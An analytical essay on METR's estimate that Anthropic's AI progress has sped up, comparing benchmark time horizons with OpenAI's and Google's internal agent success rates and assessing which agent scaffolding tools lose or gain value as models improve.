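Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when you compare its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have started from behind or tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it. The next year will provide a better test, because Anthropic now has one of the top two models on Epoch's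 index and so has little left to catch up on. If catching up was the main cause of its acceleration, its pace should drop back.

A slow baseline would also exaggerate the acceleration. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace for that period was 25% faster than the one METR measured, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

METR also lists errors in the other direction. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, reports that some growth rates have risen further recently and that AECI gains have sometimes understated gains in real-world impact. In mathematics, for instance, score growth hasn't sped up much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

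The objections make an acceleration of about 1.5 times quite believable, and none of them is a strong reason to think progress didn't accelerate at all. They are a bigger problem for the claim that AI caused the acceleration, because the public evidence for that claim is mainly timing and interviews.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's estimate of how much progress has sped up rose over the autumn, from 1.5 times or more in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in the later Haiku 5.5 card. In its August risk report, Anthropic had said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. It concluded that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to an AP story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

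The error bars are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, sets a threshold at AI enabling two years of progress in one. Crossing it commits the company to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, citing both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. On METR's central estimates, whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is a close call. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

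Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. Even if Claude's quarter took no human time, people would finish the research as a whole only 1.33 times as fast. So Claude-led work can't explain a doubling by itself. Most of the effect would have to come from Claude helping with work that people lead, which matches what Anthropic's staff told METR.

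Benjamin Todd extrapolated this index and concluded that Claude could lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The shape of that curve is as uncertain as METR's. The last tasks to automate may be the hardest, and they limit the total speedup. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people still did the other 10%, research would go at most ten times faster.

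Other company figures measure research progress less directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that report, gives its best-known numbers: Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, and code output per person has risen eightfold. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, because agents often write more code than a task needs and researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

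In a more relevant test from the same report, Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This improvement matters because there would be an obvious bottleneck if agents couldn't choose what to try next. But this is only one test, and Anthropic ran it on its own models.

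### From a faster pace to a forecast

METR measured one change of pace. If Anthropic's progress doubled in speed once and then held that speed, growth would still be exponential, with a shorter doubling time. Forecasts that AI will take over AI research in 2027 generally depend on the pace continuing to increase.

The AI Futures Project allows for this with a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. This setting can move the project's dates by two decades. A simplified version, in which d is the length of each doubling relative to the one before, shows why the effect is so large. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon in September 2026 and assumes that the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

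| d | Six doublings: tasks of over a working year | Twelve doublings: tasks of about 80 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | early 2028 | late 2028 |
| 1 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| 1.1 | early 2029 | early 2033 |

A small change in d hardly matters for one-month tasks, which are only two doublings away, but it moves the last column by more than four years. Forecasters can't read d off METR's chart, so they have to set it partly by judgement, using evidence like METR's assessment.

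The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This simple calculation suggests that by the end of that year, agents will be able to do tasks that take a little over four months if d is 1, or about eight months if d is 0.9. For the forecast to be right, either agents that can do projects of that length must be enough to take over AI research, or the loop must speed up progress much more sharply than a d of 0.9 would. Both are possible, but a single doubling of Anthropic's pace isn't enough to establish either.

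Even so, METR's finding is closer to the group's fast scenario than most people expected. Rodriguez notes that research in *AI 2027* doesn't reach double speed until early 2027, so Anthropic may be a few months ahead of that scenario. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt calls the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. By contrast, METR asked experts and superforecasters in August 2025 how likely it was that growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster said 8%.

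These forecasters are mostly reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in it. Their forecasts also depend on gains on checkable tasks carrying over to research as a whole. Naam points out that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents reliably completed inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected.

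## The case that the curve overstates useful work

Even if METR's chart is accurate and its trend lasts for years, it could be a poor guide to the work a particular company needs done. Lee points out that in real workplaces, the goal can change halfway through a task, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR acknowledged this problem when it published the chart in March 2025. Bloom and colleagues wrote then that it was unclear how the rapid growth corresponded to real-world impact.

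At the time there was little public data on how often agents complete real work of a given length. Two AI companies have since published some.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers the tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents from January to July. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose, but in the last six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. The success rate without human help was therefore less than half the reported rate for those tasks.

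On 18 November, OpenAI published an update under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), with a revised method. The new figures include only tasks that agents finished on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula for the success curve can turn these percentages into a rough time horizon. If you place each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), two success rates are just enough to solve for the horizon h and the steepness b.

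| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's new suite is about 40 hours, 18 times OpenAI's internal figure at the same success rate. The growth rates also differ widely from row to row.

### A gap of thirty or forty times

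The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that the gap is even larger and is widening. He finds that agents reach 80% success on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

Naam compares these figures with the models' expected horizons on METR's benchmark, which he estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index using a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. His estimates are almost nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

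Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in agents' tools. Google's nine-minute figure doesn't appear to include the same allowance. Google's chart also covers only one period, so the claim that the gap is widening depends on OpenAI's data. Naam finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

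The rough calculation above supports him at an 80% success rate but much less at 50%. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, they grew about 3.8-fold between March and October, so the gap would have widened threefold at 80% but only by about half at 50%. OpenAI's agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and holds down the 80% horizon.

The 80% figure is also sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had completed 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, because slightly worse results on long tasks make the curve steeper. The 50% horizon would barely change. This calculation uses only two bands, both far above 16 minutes, so Naam's own estimate of the 80% horizon may well be better. But a claim about growth should hold at more than one success rate before anyone bases a large decision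 on it.

The success rate that matters depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task would take an engineer three hours, and writing the request and checking the result take half an hour. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 hours, or about 53 minutes per attempt. If writing and checking take an hour and a half, the same agent wastes time. This assumes the engineer can recognise a failure, which isn't always easy. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work at OpenAI that looked finished could contain mistakes that needed substantial correction.

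Naam's pessimism is justified for work that nobody will check, because that work needs a success rate well above 50%. Marcus similarly objects that the 50% success rate in METR's chart does not measure reliable performance.

### What could explain the gap

Part of the gap arises because the two measures use different people's time. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would take, presumably someone who knows the company's systems. METR has estimated that this difference in familiarity could change the time by as much as a factor of ten, as Naam acknowledges. Removing the full factor of ten would reduce his gaps from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4 times, or only six or seven months of progress at the recent rate.

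This explains much of the gap, but a company whose engineers know their own code still has to plan with the shorter figure. If an agent can do a task that would take a newcomer 40 hours, it may save those engineers only four.

Impossible requests greatly shorten the time horizon measured at high success rates. Suppose that nobody could complete 10% of requests as written. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the rest. On October's curve, that would make the 80% horizon look almost two thirds too short, but the 50% horizon only about 30% too short. If a fifth of requests are impossible, no agent can get above 80%, however short the task. METR removes confusing tasks from its suite, so its benchmark largely avoids this penalty.

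Naam says that changing his allowance for such requests doesn't alter his overall conclusions, and he's probably right. Even another threefold correction would leave an 11-fold gap at OpenAI. Closing the gap completely would take both that correction and the full tenfold difference in timing, and it's unlikely that both are that large.

The growth rate is harder to interpret because staff choose what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. If people delegate harder work as agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than capability. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 70% to 85% on easy tasks and from 20% to 35% on hard ones. If the share of hard tasks also rises from 30% to 60%, the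 overall success rate stays at 55%.

Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve this, because tasks of the same length can be very different, as OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work for August to October shows. The table combines OpenAI's summary with further figures from TechRadar and from a Russian technology site's report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

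| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Some of these categories are broader than others, and the low rates may partly reflect longer tasks. Still, the two lowest rates are for building software, which is what most of METR's tasks involve, so agents being good at code and bad at everything else can't fully explain the gap. Code that has to work inside a large existing system is probably much harder for agents than a self-contained programming task of the same length.

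The bias can also run the other way, because staff who know what agents are bad at won't ask them to do it. Success rates on delegated tasks are therefore likely to be higher than they would be on all of the company's work. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents in the first eight months of the year. But the September post reports that people delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time, so the growth in success rates would understate how much the agents improved. The size of both effects is unknown, so five months is a loose estimate of the internal doubling time.

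### Tasks that need judgement

The company data comes from tasks whose outcomes a classifier could judge. Choosing a research direction is harder to score, so it is harder to train for with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning is the main reason coding has improved so fast, other work could improve at a different rate.

In November 2026 METR added some tasks of this kind to its evaluations. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

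According to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". It is unclear how a design can be above the bar without being useful, and a second-hand summary may have lost some of METR's distinctions. Even so, models have improved a lot at evaluation design in a year, but they still don't do it well enough to replace a researcher.

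A scale like this can't be turned into a doubling time, because there is no way to tell whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger or smaller than the step from borderline to good. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the results.

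Specialists at OpenAI describe a similar limit, saying that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Researchers in safety and post-training credited people with all the main ideas, while some in pretraining had developed ideas with Codex. One pretraining specialist thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

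In Anthropic's test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, which seems to count against the view that the curve overstates useful work. But that test involved choosing the next step in an existing project, a much narrower task than deciding what a good evaluation would measure. An agent could be excellent at choosing next steps and still need a person to set up the project.

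### How messy METR's tasks are

METR has tried to measure how far its benchmark is from ordinary work. It defined 16 "messiness factors", such as whether a single mistake can ruin the task or whether the environment changes while the agent works, and gave each task a point for every factor that applied. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites an average score of 3.2 out of 16 for the longer tasks, with none above 8, and METR's estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

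Witkin points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argues that this should have been METR's main result, since METR considers these tasks closer to real work. The best model in that paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 30% figure is now far out of date, but his objection doesn't depend on the exact number.

METR responds that its results were fairly consistent across levels of messiness. Agents can still do worse on messy tasks while improving on them at the same rate, in which case the chart would overstate their ability on those tasks but show the right rate of improvement. But METR could check this only up to a messiness score of 8, and it is not yet known, even with the judgement tasks, whether the same holds for a task that scores 12.

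### Witkin's objections to the human times

Witkin thinks the human times that METR compares agents against are a bigger problem than the unrealistic tasks. For HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, 140 engineers made 563 attempts. METR used 286 successful attempts for the 97 HCAST tasks in its original suite, or about three per task. It recruited the engineers mainly through its staff's professional network. It also paid them by the hour, which Witkin says rewarded them for working slowly.

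Three people per task is few, but the errors partly cancel across tasks. If engineers typically differ by a factor of two, the average time for one task could easily be off by 50%, but the average over all 97 would be off by only about 4%. A bias shared by all the engineers wouldn't cancel. For example, if METR's contacts are unusually good, their times are too short, and the chart understates what agents can do. Witkin is right that the sample is unrepresentative, but we can't infer the direction of the error from that alone.

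The pay scheme also gave engineers less reason to work slowly than hourly pay alone would have. Each engineer who succeeded received a bonus worth half the hourly pay for an average attempt at that task, and the fastest received a further bonus worth the full amount. An engineer who took 30% less time than average and won both bonuses earned 2.2 times the hourly pay for an average attempt. One who took 50% longer than average and won only the success bonus earned 2 times that amount, for more than double the faster engineer's hours. An engineer who didn't expect to be the fastest could still earn more by slowing down.

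Witkin's worry about contamination is harder to dismiss. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the original suite. Eleven had publicly available solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. Models may have seen some of these tasks and solutions in training. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped when METR left out public tasks, but even if memorisation explained the whole drop, that would amount to less than three months of progress.

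One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, still believed in the core results but said that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The objections here support the same view. If every estimate of how long a task takes a human were three times too long, every horizon would also be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The errors distort the trend only if they change with task length or with the model's release date.

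### Code that passes its tests

Automated scoring of code usually means running a set of tests, but a company has to maintain the code afterwards. METR tested early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that they often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because it had too few tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was of poor quality (*Research Update*, 2025). In a follow-up note in March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would not merge many of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

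Even a moderate rejection rate shortens the useful horizon a lot. Suppose maintainers reject a third of the code that passes its tests. An agent then has to pass the tests 75% of the time for half of its attempts to be usable. On Claude Opus 4.5's fairly flat curve, that would shorten the horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 43 minutes. If the rejection rate stays the same as models improve, the usable horizon grows as fast as the measured one. It grows faster if code quality also improves.

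A little evidence comes from newer models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that after METR gave agents the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though he didn't find many of them very original. Ordinary projects may well accept a smaller share of agents' ideas, because a speedrun has an exact target and few long-term maintenance needs.

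METR's productivity trials test usefulness more directly. They measure how long developers take on their own work, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. These models already had horizons of around an hour, so a model could score respectably on METR's chart and still make an expert less productive.

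That changed quickly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, newer models were speeding developers up materially. The true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and does nothing for the rest, a trial that includes only the rest will show no gain.

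METR now considers this type of trial unreliable, partly because developers run several agents at once. A developer might spend two hours supervising four agents on tasks that would each take one hour by hand. Each task would take twice as long as it would without AI, but the developer would finish four hours of work in two. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once.

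Activity is much easier to count than results. The Russian report puts agents' running time at OpenAI at 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the company's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. So agents' running time per researcher rose elevenfold, while progress was only about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate.

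That comparison understates how much agents help, since the two estimates cover overlapping periods and most of the increase in agent use came after May. Models that benefited from that increase may not be finished yet. But OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as measures like code written and experiments run. OpenAI's figure is also a reason not to assume that the doubling METR found at Anthropic has happened everywhere.

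Researchers still seem to find agents useful. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the sessions where research teams help colleagues with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, so the 40% doesn't measure productivity, but people who found the agents useless would probably not have given that answer.

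### What to discount

The evidence supports heavily discounting the level of METR's curve. The table compares the dates at which agents reach a 50% success rate, with OpenAI's October data as the starting point for internal tasks. METR's hours are the time a newcomer would need for a task, while OpenAI's are probably closer to the time an experienced employee would need.

| Tasks | Doubling time | 50% horizon, autumn 2026 | Work-week tasks | One-month tasks |
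|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's | 3.6 months | about 40 hours | autumn 2026 | spring 2027 |
| OpenAI's internal | 3.6 months | 2.2 hours | early 2028 | late summer 2028 |
| OpenAI's internal | 5 months | 2.2 hours | mid-2028 | spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's internal | 7 months | 2.2 hours | spring 2029 | mid-2030 |

The lower starting point delays when agents can do one-month tasks by about 15 months, even if growth is just as fast. Slowing the doubling time from 3.6 months to five adds another nine months. Slower growth would cause the larger delay only for tasks that take a person more than a year and a half. For most plans, then, getting the starting point right matters more than settling whether the gap is widening.

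It is also reasonable to assume somewhat slower growth than the curve shows. A doubling time of about five months fits the internal data at 50% success, though changes in what staff delegate could have biased that estimate in either direction. Anyone who needs agents to work unchecked should assume much slower growth, because the time horizon at 80% success has barely increased inside OpenAI.

The range of tasks is the main reason for caution, because multiplying METR's hours by some factor can't show how much progress agents have made on work that depends on judgement. Second Thoughts compares this to manufacturing, where wind turbine prices have fallen more slowly than solar panel prices. Each kind of work may improve at its own rate, and nobody has measured the rate for tasks that depend on judgement.

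A company can run its own tests on the tasks it cares about. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a forum post, suggests that engineers save a copy of the code and a rough description of the task before they start. Once they finish, an AI turns these into a precise specification and grading conditions, which the engineers can check easily because they have just done the work. With 50 tasks of similar length in each of two periods, a rise from 23% to 46% would be about two and a half times the standard error, so a fairly small team could detect a change as large as OpenAI's. The team could also give each new model the same saved tasks, so that changes in what staff delegate wouldn't affect the comparison.

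## Which tools lose value as models improve, and which gain it

A saved set of tasks with grading conditions will be as useful for testing next year's models as this year's. Much of the other software that teams build around agents makes up for things that current models do badly, so a better model can make it pointless within months.

### Three ways to plan for the next model

On the 20VC podcast in April 2024, Sam Altman gave a well-known version of the advice to build for future models. In the transcript, *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, he says a company can either assume that models won't improve and build small things on top of today's, or assume that they will keep improving at the same pace. He thought 95% of the world should bet on improvement. Many startups had done the opposite, and he warned that OpenAI would "steamroll" them just by doing its job.

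Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, gives the same advice with a specific time frame. In a podcast transcript from Versolexis, he tells founders to build for the model that will exist in six months, and to look for things the current model does badly but will soon do well. He adds that no part of Claude Code is more than six months old.

How much better that future model will be depends on which trend you use. On METR's tasks, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would handle tasks about three times as long after six months. On OpenAI's internal tasks, they would handle tasks about 2.3 times as long at a 50% success rate, but only about 1.2 times as long at 80%. A team that checks its agents' work can therefore design for much longer tasks than today's, but a team that needs to use the work unchecked shouldn't count on tasks getting much longer.

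Other builders design for current models because their users need something that works now. In Fortune (2024), the founder of an AI startup replied to Altman that companies like his were solving real problems for real users. The software engineer Addy Osmani goes further in *Agent Harness Engineering*, claiming that a decent model with a great scaffold beats a great model with a bad scaffold.

Most of these people have a commercial interest in what they say. Altman's and Cherny's companies sell the models, so they gain when customers plan around better ones, and both companies also compete with the startups they are advising. The founder in Fortune was defending his own business. Anthropic's *Ramp*, which introduces an interview with engineers who "refuse to build for the model that exists today", is a customer page. But Altman was right that models would improve, and they have improved enormously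 since he spoke.

Teams can also avoid betting on whether progress will stay on trend by building only tools that are worth having either way. To do this, they need to distinguish gap-filling tools, which make up for something models do badly, from complementary tools, which become more valuable as models improve.

### Sorting the tools

One way to tell which tools will lose value and which will gain it is to ask whether you would still want the tool if the agent were as good as an excellent engineer. A company that hires an excellent engineer still runs tests, keeps logs and limits who can change the production database. It doesn't wipe the engineer's memory every hour or forbid work on more than one feature at a time, as some scaffolds do to agents.

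Tools that complement agents gain value because better agents do more work. Suppose an automated test suite saves a person 15 minutes of checking per change. It saves an hour a day if agents make four changes, and ten hours if they make 40.

The table sorts the common cases. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A retrieval pipeline is software that searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without affecting anything else.

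| Tool | What it supplies | Value as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets, forced small steps | Coherence on long tasks | Falls |
| Fixed retrieval pipelines | A choice of what the model reads | Probably falls |
| Fixed routing between several agents | Division of the work | Probably falls |
| Planners | A fuller specification, or a list of steps | Mixed |
| Reviewing agents | Criticism from outside the working agent | Mixed |
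| Context management | Memory beyond the context window | Mixed |
| Documentation | Facts and decisions about the project | Rises, except for advice on how to work |
| Tests and task-specific evaluations | A way to tell whether the work is right | Rises |
| Sandboxes, permissions and logs | Limits on the agent and a record of its actions | Rises |

The tools at the bottom supply information and controls that even a more capable model would need. For example, no model can infer from the code alone that the finance team has frozen a database table until an audit ends. Somebody has to write that down, and it's safer if a permission system enforces it.

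### Where scaffolds have lost value

SWE-agent, a scaffold that Princeton researchers released in 2024, relied on tools and interfaces designed for language models. More capable models no longer needed most of these, so a year later the same team wrote *mini-SWE-agent*, which has a core of about 100 lines of Python and gives the model little besides a command line. In July 2025 it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the SWE-bench team, and its documentation now lists a score above 74%. The team also uses it as the standard set-up for comparing models.

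We can't tell from this history how much value the special interfaces lost, because the models changed along with the scaffold. In a test published in February, METR (2026) held the model fixed. METR normally uses two general scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results. In Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the best one. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex.

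Neither commercial scaffold gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat its baseline in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat its baseline in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

The test was a bit unfair to the commercial products, which companies design for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though no user was there to respond. The METR researcher who ran the test thought GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model tuned for coding, might do better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would equal only about 3.6 months of progress at the recent rate.

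Training may now do part of what scaffolds used to do. OpenAI engineer Gabriel Chua has acknowledged that the company trains its Codex models together with the Codex scaffold (Willison, 2026). This makes it harder to tell whether a result is due to the model or the scaffold. It also gives outside developers less reason to expect their own scaffold to outperform the one a model was trained with.

The most detailed account of removing parts comes from an engineer at Anthropic, who in March 2026 described a scaffold of three agents for building whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported bugs. With Claude Opus 4.5, the scaffold cost more than 20 times as much to run as a single agent. But when the task was to build a program for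 making video games, the scaffold produced a game that could be played, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

An earlier version also used context resets, which start a fresh agent with a written handover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be running out of context, and resets fixed this. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so the engineer dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6 he could drop the sprints too, and the generator then worked coherently for over two hours.

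He kept the planner, since without it the generator built a smaller application than the request called for. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator only added cost on work the model could do reliably by itself, but on harder work it still caught serious gaps, such as users being unable to drag clips along the timeline in a music editor.

This is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, with no repeated runs, but his method is worth copying. He first cut the scaffold back drastically, but he couldn't match the old results or tell which missing part caused the drop. He then removed one component at a time. A team that does this with each new model will find out which of its tools no longer help.

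### Memory is a mixed case

Context management shows why it isn't enough to sort tools by name. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results with compaction on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. In compaction, the model summarises its earlier work when the context window fills up and continues from the summary. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much compaction Anthropic allowed. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. Some of that rise must come from better searching, but compaction didn't help the weakest model and seems to have helped the stronger ones a lot.

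Anthropic saw the same thing when models played Pokémon with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon, and had only reached the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges.

Software that decides for the model what to remember tends to lose value as models improve, while a simple place for the model to keep notes gains it. The same applies to retrieval and multi-agent routing. Letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter its own search results raised its BrowseComp score from 45.3% to 61.6%, and letting it decide when to start subagents raised the score slightly more. These results favour leaving such choices to the model. But Anthropic didn't report a comparison with a good fixed pipeline,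 so they don't show that fixed pipelines have become useless. Anthropic also profits when customers rely on its models for more of the work.

### Varying the scaffold and the model separately

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether changing the scaffold affects a score more than rerunning the same one. Scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points, so one run of each scaffold is weak evidence that one is better. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and repeated many of the runs. The table gives some results for the 45 hardest tasks, which should take a person at least an hour each. Ranges show where repeated runs scored differently.

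| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–11 | 13–15 | 11 |
| HY4-Preview | 23–24 | 24–26 | 21–24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |

Results differ far more between models (the rows) than between scaffolds (the columns). Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, which is about as many as changed when the same scaffold was run again. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 tasks in the plainest scaffold, while no other vendor's model solved more than 27 in any scaffold. Osmani's claim may hold for a bad scaffold, but not for a simple one.

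Some differences were real. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode on a larger set of tasks, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue a response that has hit the output limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Since the better scaffold depends on the model, a team can't assume that the best one for its current model will suit the next.

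Small gains can also matter when a model is already very good. On the larger set, Opus 5.5 passed 95.1% of tasks in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. A two-point gain would remove more than a quarter of the failures, but the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.9 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. A team that tests scaffolds on about 50 tasks can't reliably detect effects of this size. Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task test would detect even a 12-point difference only half the time.

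Scaffolds affect cost more than success rates. In Liu and Han's data, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models and three to four times as much for another. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. A team that runs thousands of tasks a day has good reason to work on its scaffold even if success rates don't improve.

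An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks, in Anthropic's own scaffold and in a neutral one. In Anthropic's scaffold, the model scored 9 points lower on the 61 repository tasks and nearly 24 points higher on the 19 programming-contest tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks, the overall difference is about one point. The contest figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 3 to 45 points, but these results are a reason for teams to compare scaffolds on the kind of work they do.

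In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied a scaffold's planning, tools and context management one at a time, using three sizes of the open model Nemotron-3 and one other model. An explicit plan helped weaker models succeed by keeping them going long enough to attempt a change to the code. Stronger models succeeded about as often without a plan, but having one made them cheaper to run because it stopped them from repeatedly checking finished work. Planning therefore kept some value as models improved, but its main benefit shifted from a higher success rate to a lower cost.

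Ready-made tools for reading and editing files similarly helped models that were poor at using the command line, but models that were good at it did well with the command line alone, at much lower cost. Fan and colleagues also let models recover old tool results that the scaffold had removed, but the models rarely used this option, and it didn't raise accuracy.

Context management mattered most when the context window was small. With 32,000 tokens, agents without it often ran out of room before they had finished, and the benefit shrank as the window grew towards 128,000. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found that in an even smaller window of about 20,000 tokens, shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The techniques are well worth having for a team that runs small models on its own hardware,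 but the result is a poor guide for a team that uses frontier models with large windows.

### One model, two scores

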